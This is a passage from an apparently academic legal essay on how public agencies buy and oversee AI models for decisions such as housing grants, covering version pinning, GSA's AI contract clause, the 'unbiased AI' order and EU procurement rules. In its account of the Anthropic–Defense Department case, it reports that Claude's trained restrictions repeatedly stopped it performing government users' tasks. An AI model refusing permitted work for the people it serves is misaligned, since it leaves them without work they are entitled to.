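The practice of approving a specific edition of a standard carries over best to AI models. An agency can test and approve one version of a model and refuse to use another until it has tested that too. To do this, it needs a contract term that keeps it on the approved version (version pinning). The Federal Register also keeps a copy of each incorporated text, which is harder to do with a model that the vendor hosts. The agency can instead save a set of test files with the model's answers, then rerun the files every month and compare the results. If the model originally preferred option B to option A in 90 of 100 runs and now does so in 60, the agency has strong evidence that something has changed, even if the version name is the same.

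The duty to explain the material also carries over to AI models. An agency can publish a plain summary of what the model does in its programme, along with its own system prompt and test results. Applicants could then object to a slant before it affected them, if the tests covered cases like theirs. The checks in Circular A-119 carry over only in part. An agency can ask how a vendor chose its raters and whether outsiders could comment, but it can't turn a company's private decisions into a consensus afterwards.

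Public access to the rule itself can't transfer, because a commercial language model contains no readable rule to publish.

The agency can supply the missing text by publishing a policy with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, or by adopting a dated edition of the charities' index. That document is then the standard, and the model's job is closer to that of an inspector applying a building code. People can read the rule, argue about it and compare the model's results with it. This works only for choices the text covers. If the policy doesn't specify how many points a sick child adds to the severity score, that number will still come from the model unless a caseworker scores the file.

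## What can public buyers now demand of AI vendors?

An agency that wants to test a new version of a model before relying on it needs the vendor to keep the old version running during the test. To explain the model to applicants, the agency may need documents that only the vendor has. The purchase contract is its main chance to secure both. US agencies have gained some useful terms since 2025, but the rules for buying commercial software still favour vendors' usual terms. The White House has also used much of its bargaining power to demand political neutrality. European authorities have more freedom to write their own terms, though a small authority may struggle to get a large vendor to accept them.

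### Buying on the vendor's usual terms

Federal agencies most often buy AI under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which covers commercial products and services. Part 12 grew out of a 1994 law meant to make the government buy more like a business. Agencies must research the market first and must generally buy a suitable commercial product if one exists. As Goodwin and Salem explain in Notice & Comment, vendors don't have to give the government broader rights than their other customers get. An agency can ask for broader rights, but the vendor can refuse.

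Under the FAR's long-standing text, agencies acquire software on the licence terms that the vendor customarily offers the public, provided those terms comply with federal law and meet the agency's needs. Agencies can't require technical information that the vendor doesn't customarily provide, and the contracting officer needs a waiver to add terms that conflict with customary commercial practice. A housing agency could easily get the model card, a summary of a model's abilities and limits that vendors commonly publish. Getting the instructions the vendor gave its raters, or a promise to keep one version running for three years, would be much harder.

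Goodwin and Salem want agencies to use Part 15 instead when AI will support decisions that courts review under the APA. Part 15 governs negotiated purchases, in which officials can discuss proposals with bidders and agree on tailored terms, such as rights to audit a model or learn how the vendor trained it. Goodwin and Salem accept that this process is slower.

They also argue that an agency generally can't buy a model under Part 12 and still comply with the APA. That goes too far, because an agency that sets its own weights and checks the model's work against them can explain its decisions without seeing the training data. Part 15 also helps less than they suggest. Under the long-standing text, an agency can use Part 15 procedures to buy a commercial product, but Part 12's policy on customary terms still applies and prevails if the two parts conflict. The agency can therefore ask for unusual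 terms in negotiation, but to insist on them it must get a waiver or commission something that isn't a commercial product.

The government's rewrite of the FAR is unlikely to remove this preference. Agencies have adopted the new text early through class deviations, which let them depart from the official regulation for a class of contracts. The Department of Commerce (2025) put all the revised parts into one deviation, effective from 15 January 2026. HHS has a similar deviation covering the new Part 15. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency, has one for Part 12, which will stay in force until GSA rescinds it or the FAR incorporates it.

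Formal rulemaking began in June 2026 with four proposed rules, according to Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations*. The final wording of the limits on unusual terms is not confirmed, but the preference for commercial terms also rests on a statute, which a regulation can't repeal. An executive order of April 2025 pushed agencies further towards commercial products by requiring extra approval to buy anything else.

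The rewrite has also left a gap in the rules for agencies' own use of AI. As of late October 2026, no federal acquisition rule governed how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

### The "unbiased AI" order

The White House has tried to add AI terms to this system. In memorandum M-25-22, of April 2025, OMB told agencies to protect government data, avoid dependence on a single vendor and favour American AI. Such memoranda instruct agencies, so a vendor has to comply only if an agency gets the terms into a contract.

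Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", issued in July 2025, allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires the model to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", with DEI as the named example. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

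In December 2025, OMB issued memorandum M-26-04, which tells agencies how to carry out the order. Agencies must obtain at least the vendor's usage policy, a model card or similar summary, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. If they need more, they can ask about the vendor's tuning, its tests for bias and any changes other companies made to the model. OMB discourages them from demanding the model's weights.

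Information about how a model was tuned could help a housing agency more than the neutrality principle does. If a document showed that raters had preferred answers that dwell on vulnerability, the agency would have good reason to check whether the model undervalues time spent waiting. But the vendor may describe its tuning only in general terms, and the agency would still have to run the tests.

### Three versions of a contract clause

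GSA went further by drafting a clause that would bind contractors directly, 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The first version, which appeared on 6 March, gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It also provided that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the vendor's discretionary policies.

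The draft added that vendors would not have to retrain the model or change its internal numbers to comply. These provisions are hard to reconcile, because a model learns many of its refusals during tuning. A vendor could have switched off a separate filter that blocked files describing domestic violence, but a learned tendency to refuse such files would have remained. The licence would also not have addressed a model that answered every request but gave too little weight to waiting time.

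GSA published a revision on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that it dropped both provisions. The new licence covered only the purposes in the contract and the commercially available features needed to fulfil it. The revision was stricter on neutrality, however. The March draft had asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system followed the principles, while the June version required them to ensure it. The June version no longer named DEI, but it listed ways ideology might enter a model, including the choice of training data, tuning and system prompts.

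In late September, GSA issued a third version, which took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that this version is a class deviation from GSA's own regulation. Officials can therefore put it into contracts now, but GSA has not yet carried out a formal rulemaking with public comment, and no dates for one are known. The wording is final for current contracts, but GSA may still change it.

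The three versions compare as follows.

| | March draft | June draft | Clause in force since October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows both principles | Contractor must ensure that it does | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
| Government testing | At any time, with benchmarks it need not disclose | The same, but it must reveal benchmarks it relies on for action over biased AI | Government keeps the right to run automated tests |
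| Notice of a planned change | 30 days for a change of AI system or service provider | 30 days for any material change, including a new model | Not confirmed |
| Notice of a harmful change | Within 7 days of identifying it | Within 7 days, or as soon as practicable if unplanned | Within 7 days |
| Suspension by the government | Until the contractor fixes the problem | The same | At any time |

The testing right is the most useful of these terms for a housing agency. The March draft would have required contractors to supply tools for running the government's tests automatically on the system officials use. The current clause lets the government assess bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", which could include the weight a model gives to waiting time. An agency could use this right to rerun its saved test files. Keeping those files secret stops a vendor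 from tuning its model to pass them. But an agency that cites the results in court should expect to disclose how it got them, because under *Costle* and similar cases it must explain the methods behind a model it relies on.

The seven-day notice would help less. A contractor must report a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes outputs less accurate. If an update put A ahead of B, the vendor probably wouldn't know, since it has no reason to test housing rankings. Even if it knew, it could reasonably deny that a slightly different balance between two legitimate factors was "bias". The notice may also come after the change. An agency that ranks 200 applicants a day could make 1,000 decisions with the new version over five working days before it learned of the change.

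The March draft had a better protection, which would have required contractors to make reasonable efforts to give the government a new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days before a major replacement and 15 days before a minor one. An agency could then have run its old files through both models. It is not confirmed whether the current clause keeps this overlap.

The drafts also required less documentation than they seemed to. The March version covered a system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters", but vendors had to provide only commercial documents that already existed. No vendor is likely to have a document on how its model weighs housing need. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June version added an exception for trade secrets.

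*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause prevails over a vendor's conflicting usage policy or terms of service, including terms a user accepts by clicking. This doesn't restore the "any lawful" licence, because the clause overrides a usage restriction only where the clause gives the government a contrary right.

The current clause applies when the government buys a language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and government data passes through it. It doesn't cover tools that contractors use only internally. GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts through which many agencies buy, but whether it did so on time is unconfirmed. An agency that buys outside GSA's contracts may not get these terms.

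### What vendors objected to

Companies and trade groups filed more than 75 comments on the June version. Palantir, which sells software platforms that run other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw it. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir argued GSA had no authority to make a governmentwide rule. Palantir also called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's "probabilistic AI system" does. It complained that the obligations were incompatible with customary commercial practice, which is the argument that Part 12 gives vendors a basis to make.

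Nvidia objected on behalf of companies that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download. The June version required contractors to pass obligations down to a model's developer, even if the developer had no relationship with the government and never received its data. Nvidia argued that this would shut open-weight models out of federal contracts. Microsoft shared the concern about open and third-party models, and both companies signed a letter from more than 230 firms supporting open-weight models.

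This objection matters for public law as well as for sales. An agency that downloads an open-weight model gets a fixed copy to run on its own machines, which strengthens its claim that the decisions are its own. GSA partly accepted the criticism. Contractors no longer have to pass down the clause's foreign-control rules for "fully open" models, whose developers publish their code and data as well as the weights (the model's internal numbers). The exception doesn't cover models whose developers publish only the weights.

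Other groups focused on neutrality. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that a contractor who operates someone else's model can't guarantee that the model is neutral. BSA, which represents software companies, wanted to limit the neutrality duty to commercially reasonable efforts. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) asked GSA to disclose its neutrality tests and give contractors time to fix problems.

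GSA then removed most of the "unbiased AI" wording. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Tillipman, the procurement scholar, welcomed the change and considered the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually". But contractors must still describe on request how they test for the principles, and the government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said this phrase could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the new version was much less open to political misuse than the earlier ones, but warned that it still left officials some room to "force the hand of a vendor".

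A vendor that disagrees with officials about neutrality also risks money. After termination for breach, the current clause makes the vendor liable for the cost of removing its system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $2 million order, the vendor could owe up to $500,000 in addition to losing the business.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The most serious conflict so far over vendors' terms was about what the government could use a model for. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In later negotiations, Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance,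 but the department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

Anthropic made the disagreement public in early 2026. President Trump called its position an attempt to "strong-arm" the government and ordered agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Defense Department had relied on two legal powers.

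Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled on 27 August 2026, and FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reported the ruling the next day. The D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington decided the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), by two votes to one on 25 September.

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
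|---|---|---|
| Government action | The President's ban and one supply-chain designation | A separate exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Statutory claims | Designation arbitrary and capricious, because Hegseth hadn't followed established processes | Exclusion lawful, because the department had ample support for finding a risk that the Act covers |
| First Amendment | Unlawful retaliation against a critic | No violation, because the reason was Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
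| Due process | Violated, because Anthropic didn't get the notice it was due | Satisfied by prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |

Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", but objected to the broad measures it took beyond that. She did not hold that the government must accept a vendor's usage limits. She also rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim and its claims against agencies that had taken no action on the ban or only temporary steps.

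The D.C. Circuit paid more attention to how Claude works. The 2018 Act lets an agency exclude a supplier to protect national security against the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and trains it to follow a constitution of principles and values. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. There was also a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation then under way. The court held that the department could reasonably doubt whether Claude would perform as needed.

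An appeals court has now accepted that values trained into a commercial model can interfere with a public body's work. But the court treated this as a security risk, and nobody asked it whether an agency that *follows* such a model has given away its discretion. A refusal is also easier to deal with than a slanted ranking, because the official knows that the vendor's limits caused it and can use another tool. An official who gets a slanted recommendation to "fund B" sees nothing unusual.

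Both rulings stand for now. The D.C. Circuit's decision supports keeping Claude out of the department's systems and its contractors' work for it, while Lin's ruling covers the wider ban and the other designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Neither a decision on the request nor a government appeal against Lin's ruling has been confirmed.

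Other vendors have to judge how far they can resist public buyers' demands. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the trade association CCIA, criticises the ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. A housing agency could hardly claim that a vendor's refusal to disclose its tuning threatens national security, but a vendor with large defence contracts may still hesitate to refuse any agency.

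### Whose values does neutrality remove?

Requiring neutrality does not settle how to rank the two housing applicants, because the weights that favour B are no more partisan than those that favour A. Even equal weights, which give B the grant by 8.0 to 5.5, reflect a view that a point of waiting matters as much as a point of severity. A vendor could satisfy both principles completely and still be the one who chooses how to weigh waiting against severity.

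The principles may help with a different problem, because the government's tests might find a consistent political slant if tuning had given a model one. Truthfulness is also plainly desirable in a model that summarises files. The President is elected and supervises federal agencies, so the executive has a better claim than a vendor to influence their choices. Replacing a private company's values with the administration's therefore removes part of the objection to private power.

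It does not satisfy the statute, however, because Congress decides which factors count. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Environmental Protection Agency declined to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, partly because the President preferred voluntary programmes and wanted flexibility in international negotiations. The Supreme Court held the refusal arbitrary because the decision depended, under the statute, on whether the gases endangered public health or welfare, and those reasons didn't address that. An agency would have the same difficulty defending a ranking by saying that the vendor had tuned the model to suit the White House.

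The two can also conflict directly. The Fair Housing Act requires federal agencies to actively further fair housing through their housing programmes. A vendor that feared any mention of racial segregation would count as "ideological content" might tune its model to omit the subject. An agency that relied on the model's summaries could then overlook a factor that Congress requires it to consider, which *State Farm* forbids. Officials made the opposite error when they ended the humanities grants using a political test that no statute had made a ground for doing so.

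The order leaves agencies a way to avoid this, because it permits judgments that the user asks for. An agency can list the statute's factors and the weight it gives each one in the system prompt, and a model that applies them is following instructions rather than a hidden ideology. Vendors might still tune their models cautiously to protect their contracts. Such tuning would affect every agency that used the model, without the public comment that a regulation would receive. Agencies should therefore test for topics that a model avoids as well as opinions that it gives unprompted.

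### Buying AI under EU procurement law

Constantin (2026) claims in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the dispute could not have happened the same way in Europe. EU law does limit the grounds on which an authority may exclude a bidder from an ordinary contract, but member states have more freedom in defence and national security.

The main EU law is Directive 2014/24, which doesn't include Part 12's preference for the vendor's customary terms. An authority may set its own technical requirements and contract conditions if they relate to what it is buying, are proportionate and don't unjustifiably restrict competition. It must announce them at the start. A Lisbon housing authority could therefore require every bidder to keep a tested version available for two years. It normally couldn't name one company's model without also accepting equivalents.

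The directive also allows negotiation in some cases, including when no readily available product would meet the authority's needs without adaptation. This resembles Part 15, but the authority may not bargain away the minimum requirements it announced. It therefore has to know what it needs from a model before it talks to vendors. If it asks for version pinning only after choosing a winner, it may be too late, because a substantial change to a contract generally requires a new competition.

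That rule could also apply to the vendor's own updates. A routine upgrade at the same price probably isn't a substantial change. Replacing a model that summarises files with one that also recommends decisions might be, if other companies would have bid for the larger job. The authority can reduce the risk by stating clearly and precisely in the original contract which updates it will accept and how it will approve them.

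Many small purchases fall outside the directive. Since January 2026, it has covered local and regional authorities' contracts for goods and most services worth at least €216,000. A hundred chatbot licences at €20 a month each cost €96,000 over four years, so an authority could buy them under lighter national rules. Staff could then use them on housing files, although the price would not have indicated that the purchase involved a value choice.

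The European Commission planned to propose a revision of the procurement directives in 2026, partly to simplify procedures and give some preference to European suppliers. It is not confirmed whether the Commission has published the proposal. The 2014 rules apply until the EU adopts new ones and any transition period ends.

### Model clauses and Italian source code

European authorities can use model contractual clauses when buying AI. A network of procurement specialists supported by the Commission published the updated clauses in March 2025. One set is for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter set is for other systems. The clauses are voluntary, and authorities may adapt them for use as an annex to a full contract. The clauses don't cover matters such as price, liability or intellectual property in general.

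The high-risk set turns many of the AI Act's duties into contract terms that the buyer can enforce. It covers risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and audits, so an authority can secure these protections before the Act's postponed duties apply. It also requires the supplier to help explain individual decisions by identifying the main factors behind a result and the changes to the input that would have produced a different one. This closely matches what the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

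A supplier could easily keep that promise for a system with fixed weights. The vendor of a general language model could test changed inputs, but it may be unable to identify the main factors with any confidence. It might therefore refuse the clause, or sign it and supply an explanation the model wrote. A company that resells access to someone else's model is in an even weaker position, because it can't promise records it has never seen.

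A vendor that sells in both the US and the EU may also face conflicting demands. Under GSA's March and June drafts, a contractor had 30 days after winning a contract to disclose whether it had configured its model to comply with foreign rules, which would include the AI Act. Disclosure alone is harmless, but a US official might suspect that a change made to reduce discrimination under European law was "ideological".

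Italy has gone furthest in writing transparency into procurement law. Article 30 of its 2023 procurement code encourages public buyers to automate their purchasing, including with AI. When they acquire such tools, they must ensure access to the source code, its documentation and anything else useful for understanding how the tool works. They must also require support for correcting errors and unwanted effects. Bidders have a right to know that automation is involved and to receive meaningful information about its logic, and a person must be able to check, confirm or reject the result. These rules largely codify the principles the Council of State developed in the cases about teachers' posts.

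Article 30 governs tools for awarding and managing public contracts, so it would not apply to housing grants. Read literally, it also makes it hard to use a closed commercial model to score bids, since the vendor is unlikely to release its code. An Italian buyer might argue that disclosing its own software, system prompt and scoring rules is enough, but a court might not accept that if the model itself ranked the bids. An open-weight model would make compliance easier, though its code would not show how it weighs price against quality. The buyer can set that weighting openly in the tender documents, where EU law already requires most buyers to state the relative weight of their award criteria.

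## Which contract terms would cure which legal defect?

A contract can give a public body much of the control and evidence it needs to defend its decisions in court, but few do. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Of these provisions, 77% were boilerplate, 5.3% concerned transparency (including audit rights) and 2.4% concerned fairness and accountability. Counting provisions is a rough measure, because one strong audit clause can give a public body more control than ten weak ones.

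They also describe a system that Michigan bought in 2013 to detect unemployment benefit fraud with algorithms. Over two years it wrongly accused more than 34,000 people. Neither the contract for that system nor the one for its replacement had meaningful terms on algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent audits.

### Buying equipment or making policy

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that what they call a procurement mindset lets any policy choices in software take effect without anyone at the agency having considered them. Officials buy software as they would buy equipment, under rules meant mainly to secure a good price and fair competition, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge the purchase. The paper cites a study of 42 agencies in 23 states, in which only one jurisdiction could supply its algorithm and explain in detail how it was developed.

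They argue that officials should treat a purchase as policymaking when the system's design limits staff discretion or involves a value choice. They rely partly on cases about numbers. In *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974), the D.C. Circuit held that the public should have had a say in guidelines that converted a prisoner's offence and personal history into a range of months to serve. In *Hoctor v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1996), another appeals court rejected an internal memo that turned a general duty to fence in dangerous animals into a minimum height of eight feet. Turning "greatest need" into a weight of 0.7 on severity is a similar step.

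Under this approach, an agency would have to answer four questions and give reasons:

- What is the system trying to achieve?
- Which data does it use, and how does it treat them?
- What does the type of model assume, and where does it fail?
- How will staff work with it?

*Pickus* and *Hoctor* concerned public consultation, which the APA doesn't generally require for grants and benefits. A housing agency must still give reasons for its choices, and Mulligan and Bamberger accept that it could give them through other procedures.

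They also recommend "contestable design", which lets staff see and change the settings that involve values. For example, HunchLab, a police patrol tool, lets each community set how much more a murder counts than a burglary. An agency that uses a language model can do the same by keeping the weights it gives to such priorities in ordinary software.

### Matching terms to defects

Each term below addresses a defect that could make reliance on a model unlawful, but only if the agency also does the work listed in the last column.

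| Legal defect | Contract term | What the agency must do itself |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides what "need" means, so nobody with authority has made the value choice | The model applies the agency's written criteria and flags questions they don't cover | Adopt criteria and weights, give reasons for them and publish them |
| Hidden instructions introduce factors the statute doesn't allow | Disclosure of the behaviour specification and every system prompt, including those of resellers | Compare them with the statute and write its own system prompt |
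| An update changes the agency's practice without its knowledge | Version pinning, advance notice and a period when both versions run | Test each update, then accept or refuse it with reasons |
| The agency can't show that the model is fit for the task | Rights to test and audit the model, and to publish the results | Test it on realistic files and check results for different groups |
| The record doesn't show what the model did or who decided | Logs of each input, output, model version and system prompt | Keep the logs with the case file and record the official's own reasons |
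| The agency can't explain or defend a refusal | Help with explanations, reruns of disputed files and evidence for court | Give true reasons with the decision and check them against the file |
| Trade secrets prevent a fair challenge | The vendor may ask for restricted access but may not withhold material from a court or regulator | Refuse broader secrecy terms, and don't rely on results it can't explain |
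| The agency can't afford to leave, so it accepts a defective model | Exit without penalty, export of data and a transition period | Keep a manual procedure or a second model ready |

A right to see the system prompts is more useful than a right to see the behaviour specification, which some vendors already publish, because the prompts apply directly to the agency's files. A right to the logs is less useful if the agency's own software sends the files to the model, because the agency can then keep most of the logs itself.

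Logging terms can conflict with exit terms. GSA's June draft clause required contractors to securely delete government data when a contract ended and certify that they had done so, according to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026). Under such a term, an agency could lose evidence it needed for a pending appeal if it hadn't exported its logs first.

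### Sample wording

The three clauses below cover the agency's criteria, version pinning, and records for appeals. A lawyer would have to adapt them to local law, and the numbers are only examples.

> **Criteria.** The Vendor shall configure the System to apply the criteria and definitions in Schedule A, which only the Agency may change. Where Schedule A does not settle a question, the System shall flag the question and leave the score blank. The System shall give the result that Schedule A requires in at least 98% of the Agency's test files.

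> **Versions.** The Vendor shall process the Agency's files only with the model version, system prompt and settings in Schedule B, and shall keep that version, prompt and settings available until the date stated there. The Vendor shall give 90 days' written notice of any proposed change and let the Agency use both versions during that time. No change takes effect until the Agency accepts it in writing. If the Vendor breaches this clause, it shall identify every file that an unapproved version processed.

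> **Records and challenges.** For each file, the Vendor shall give the Agency a readable record of the input, output, model version, system prompt and time. If a person challenges a decision, the Vendor shall rerun the file as the Agency directs and answer the Agency's questions within ten working days. The Vendor may ask a court or regulator to limit who sees confidential information, but may not withhold that information from the court or regulator.

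The first clause includes a pass mark because no vendor can honestly promise that its tuning will never affect a score. A vendor is more likely to accept a test it can pass, and the agency can prove a breach more easily. A breach mainly gives the agency a claim against the vendor. To put things right for applicants, the agency has to know whose cases to reopen, so the second clause includes a list of files.

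### How long can an agency keep a version?

OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to act faster. Specialised variants get three months, and preview models may get only two weeks. But on 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave only three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4.1, the model whose behaviour had shifted in Facchini's tests.

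Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired. Anthropic gave exactly 60 days' notice before retiring Claude Opus 4.5, a version dated November 2025, on 22 January 2027. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host, so an agency needs a commitment from whichever company runs the service.

These periods are short compared with government contracts. Kim and Kesari report an average length of seven years in a separate set of more than 600 state AI contracts. If each version lasted 14 months, an agency would go through six versions during a seven-year contract. Version pinning therefore gives the agency time to test a replacement, but seldom lets it keep the same model for the whole contract. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, which would help an agency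 rerun old cases for an appeal.

### Replaying 1,000 closed cases

Suppose the vendor offers the housing agency a new version of the model that scores files for severity and waiting time. (The figures here are hypothetical.) The agency's software weights severity at 0.7 and waiting time at 0.3, then compares each total with the lowest total that won a grant in that applicant's round. Before accepting the update, the agency runs 1,000 closed cases through both versions.

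The new version moves 38 applicants across the funding line, which is 3.8% of the cases. The contract sets a limit of 1%, or ten cases, so the old version stays in use while officials examine the 38.

They may find that the new version is better. If 12 cases moved because the new version read a date that the old one missed, those changes are corrections, and the agency should consider reopening the original decisions. If the other 26 moved because the new version adds a point of severity for a sick child, the agency has found a value choice that its policy doesn't cover. It should make that choice itself, add it to its criteria and test both versions again.

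The agency has to count changed decisions case by case, because totals can hide them. If 19 applicants gained a grant and 19 lost one, the approval rate would stay the same even though 38 people got a different answer. Similarly, *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same task and got a success rate close to 96% each time, but the number of valid answers varied between runs for 10 of the 43 items.

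Such variation also makes it harder to choose a limit, because some cases may cross the funding line even when nothing has changed. *LLM4Trust* (2026) measures the variation with an "inconsistency rate", the share of items for which repeated runs don't all produce identical output. The housing agency needs a narrower measure, the number of cases that cross the funding line when it runs the old version twice.

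Suppose that number averages four in 1,000. If the cases vary independently, the count would exceed ten by chance in about 0.3% of replays. A limit of ten, or 1%, would cause few false alarms, and chance would be very unlikely to explain a count of 38. But if the old version moved 30 cases when compared with itself, almost any update would exceed the 1% limit, even one that changed nothing. Raising the limit to 5% would hide the problem. The agency should first make the scoring more stable or give the model a simpler task.

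Agencies used to be able to reduce this variation by lowering a model's "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Even at a temperature of zero, hosted models don't always repeat their answers, although *M-GATE* (2026) explains that the remaining variation is limited to the few items on which two answers are almost equally likely. Users can't change the setting on GPT-5, and Anthropic removed it from the October 2026 version of its programming interface.

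*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) likewise found that the underlying variation matters when a model gives a word a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, but has little effect when the probability is near 0 or 1. In the housing programme, the unstable scores are therefore likely to be those for files where the model rates the evidence as evenly balanced. The agency could score each file five times and use the middle score, but send any file whose scores fall on both sides of the line to a caseworker.

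The limit has to be high enough to allow for random variation. How much higher it can go depends on how many changed outcomes the agency is willing to leave unexamined, which is itself a value choice. In a programme with 10,000 applicants a year, a 1% limit corresponds to 100 people. With a sample of 1,000, an update that would change 1.5% of cases would still pass the test about 12% of the time. A larger sample would catch more of these updates.

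The agency should set separate limits for legally protected groups. Ten changed cases pass the overall test, but if all ten belong to a group of 50 disabled applicants, the update has changed the result for a fifth of that group. The agency should also set every limit before seeing the results, when officials are not under deadline pressure to be lenient.

### Do vendors' disclosures inform buyers?

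*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines a form that many US state and local governments use to question AI vendors. The GovAI Coalition, a network of such governments, wrote the form's 23 open-ended questions. The researchers analysed 39 completed forms, and two researchers scored the answers on a three-point scale. The team also interviewed ten public officials and nine people who worked for vendors.

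Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got top marks for this. Twenty-two got the lowest mark for training data. Twenty-one reported no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but didn't describe the test.

The interviews help explain these gaps. Vendors feared that competitors could obtain their answers through public records requests. Some had built their products on another company's model and didn't know how that company had trained it. Many vendors also saw the form as a chance to advertise, partly because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable register. Some officials asked for evidence about training data, while one didn't want technical detail and only cared whether the product solved the problem.

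The researchers concluded that the form works better as the start of a conversation than as a basis for judging quality, and recommended using audits, pilots and tests alongside it. Their study didn't measure whether buyers who read the forms chose better products. The vendors in the study also answered voluntarily and expected their answers to become public, so a contract that required confidential answers might get more information from vendors.

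Kim and Kesari want states to make fact sheets a condition of awarding and renewing contracts. That would probably reduce blank answers, but a vendor could still write something as vague as "high accuracy". A housing agency would learn more by asking how many errors the system makes on 500 of the agency's own test files, broken down by type of applicant. A reseller could answer that even if it knew nothing about the original training data.

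### From the contract file to the court record

Contract terms give the agency evidence that an applicant may never see. Caputo proposes adding a "Model and System Dossier" to the record that courts review. It would set out the system's role in decisions, its data, tests, known failures and monitoring, a log of every change, and the officials responsible. It would list the agency's audit rights and explain what the vendor had refused to disclose, and why. An applicant could then challenge a rejection on the ground that, for example, the agency had never tested the model on families with children.

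Under Caputo's material-model-change trigger, an agency would decide whether an update needs more than a log entry by considering whether it changed outcomes, the factors behind them, the effects on particular groups or the system's basic structure. After a material change, the agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects. The replay test would supply much of the evidence on whether a change was material, and 38 changed results in 1,000 would be a strong reason to treat the housing update as material.

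US courts have limited power to impose this procedure. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court held that courts may not require public consultation on changes to interpretive rules when the APA doesn't. Caputo replies that a material update changes the rule the agency applies in practice, so the APA's existing procedure for amending rules should cover it. That argument is weaker for housing grants, because the APA's exemption for grants and benefits could apply to the amendment too. Congress could remove the doubt by legislating.

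Caputo also proposes "deference to audit" when courts review the agency's use of AI. If an agency met a defined audit standard and an independent body confirmed this, a court would presume that the technical parts of its decision were reasonable. Challengers could still win by proving a specific flaw, such as a bias that the audit had missed. Caputo suggests that agencies' own audit units, inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office could share the auditing.

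An audit couldn't confirm that 0.7 is the right weight for severity. Caputo accepts that no technical system can legitimately settle such questions, and would require the agency to explain in the record how it chose any settings that involve values. Without that requirement, courts might defer to a value choice because it came with a good test report.

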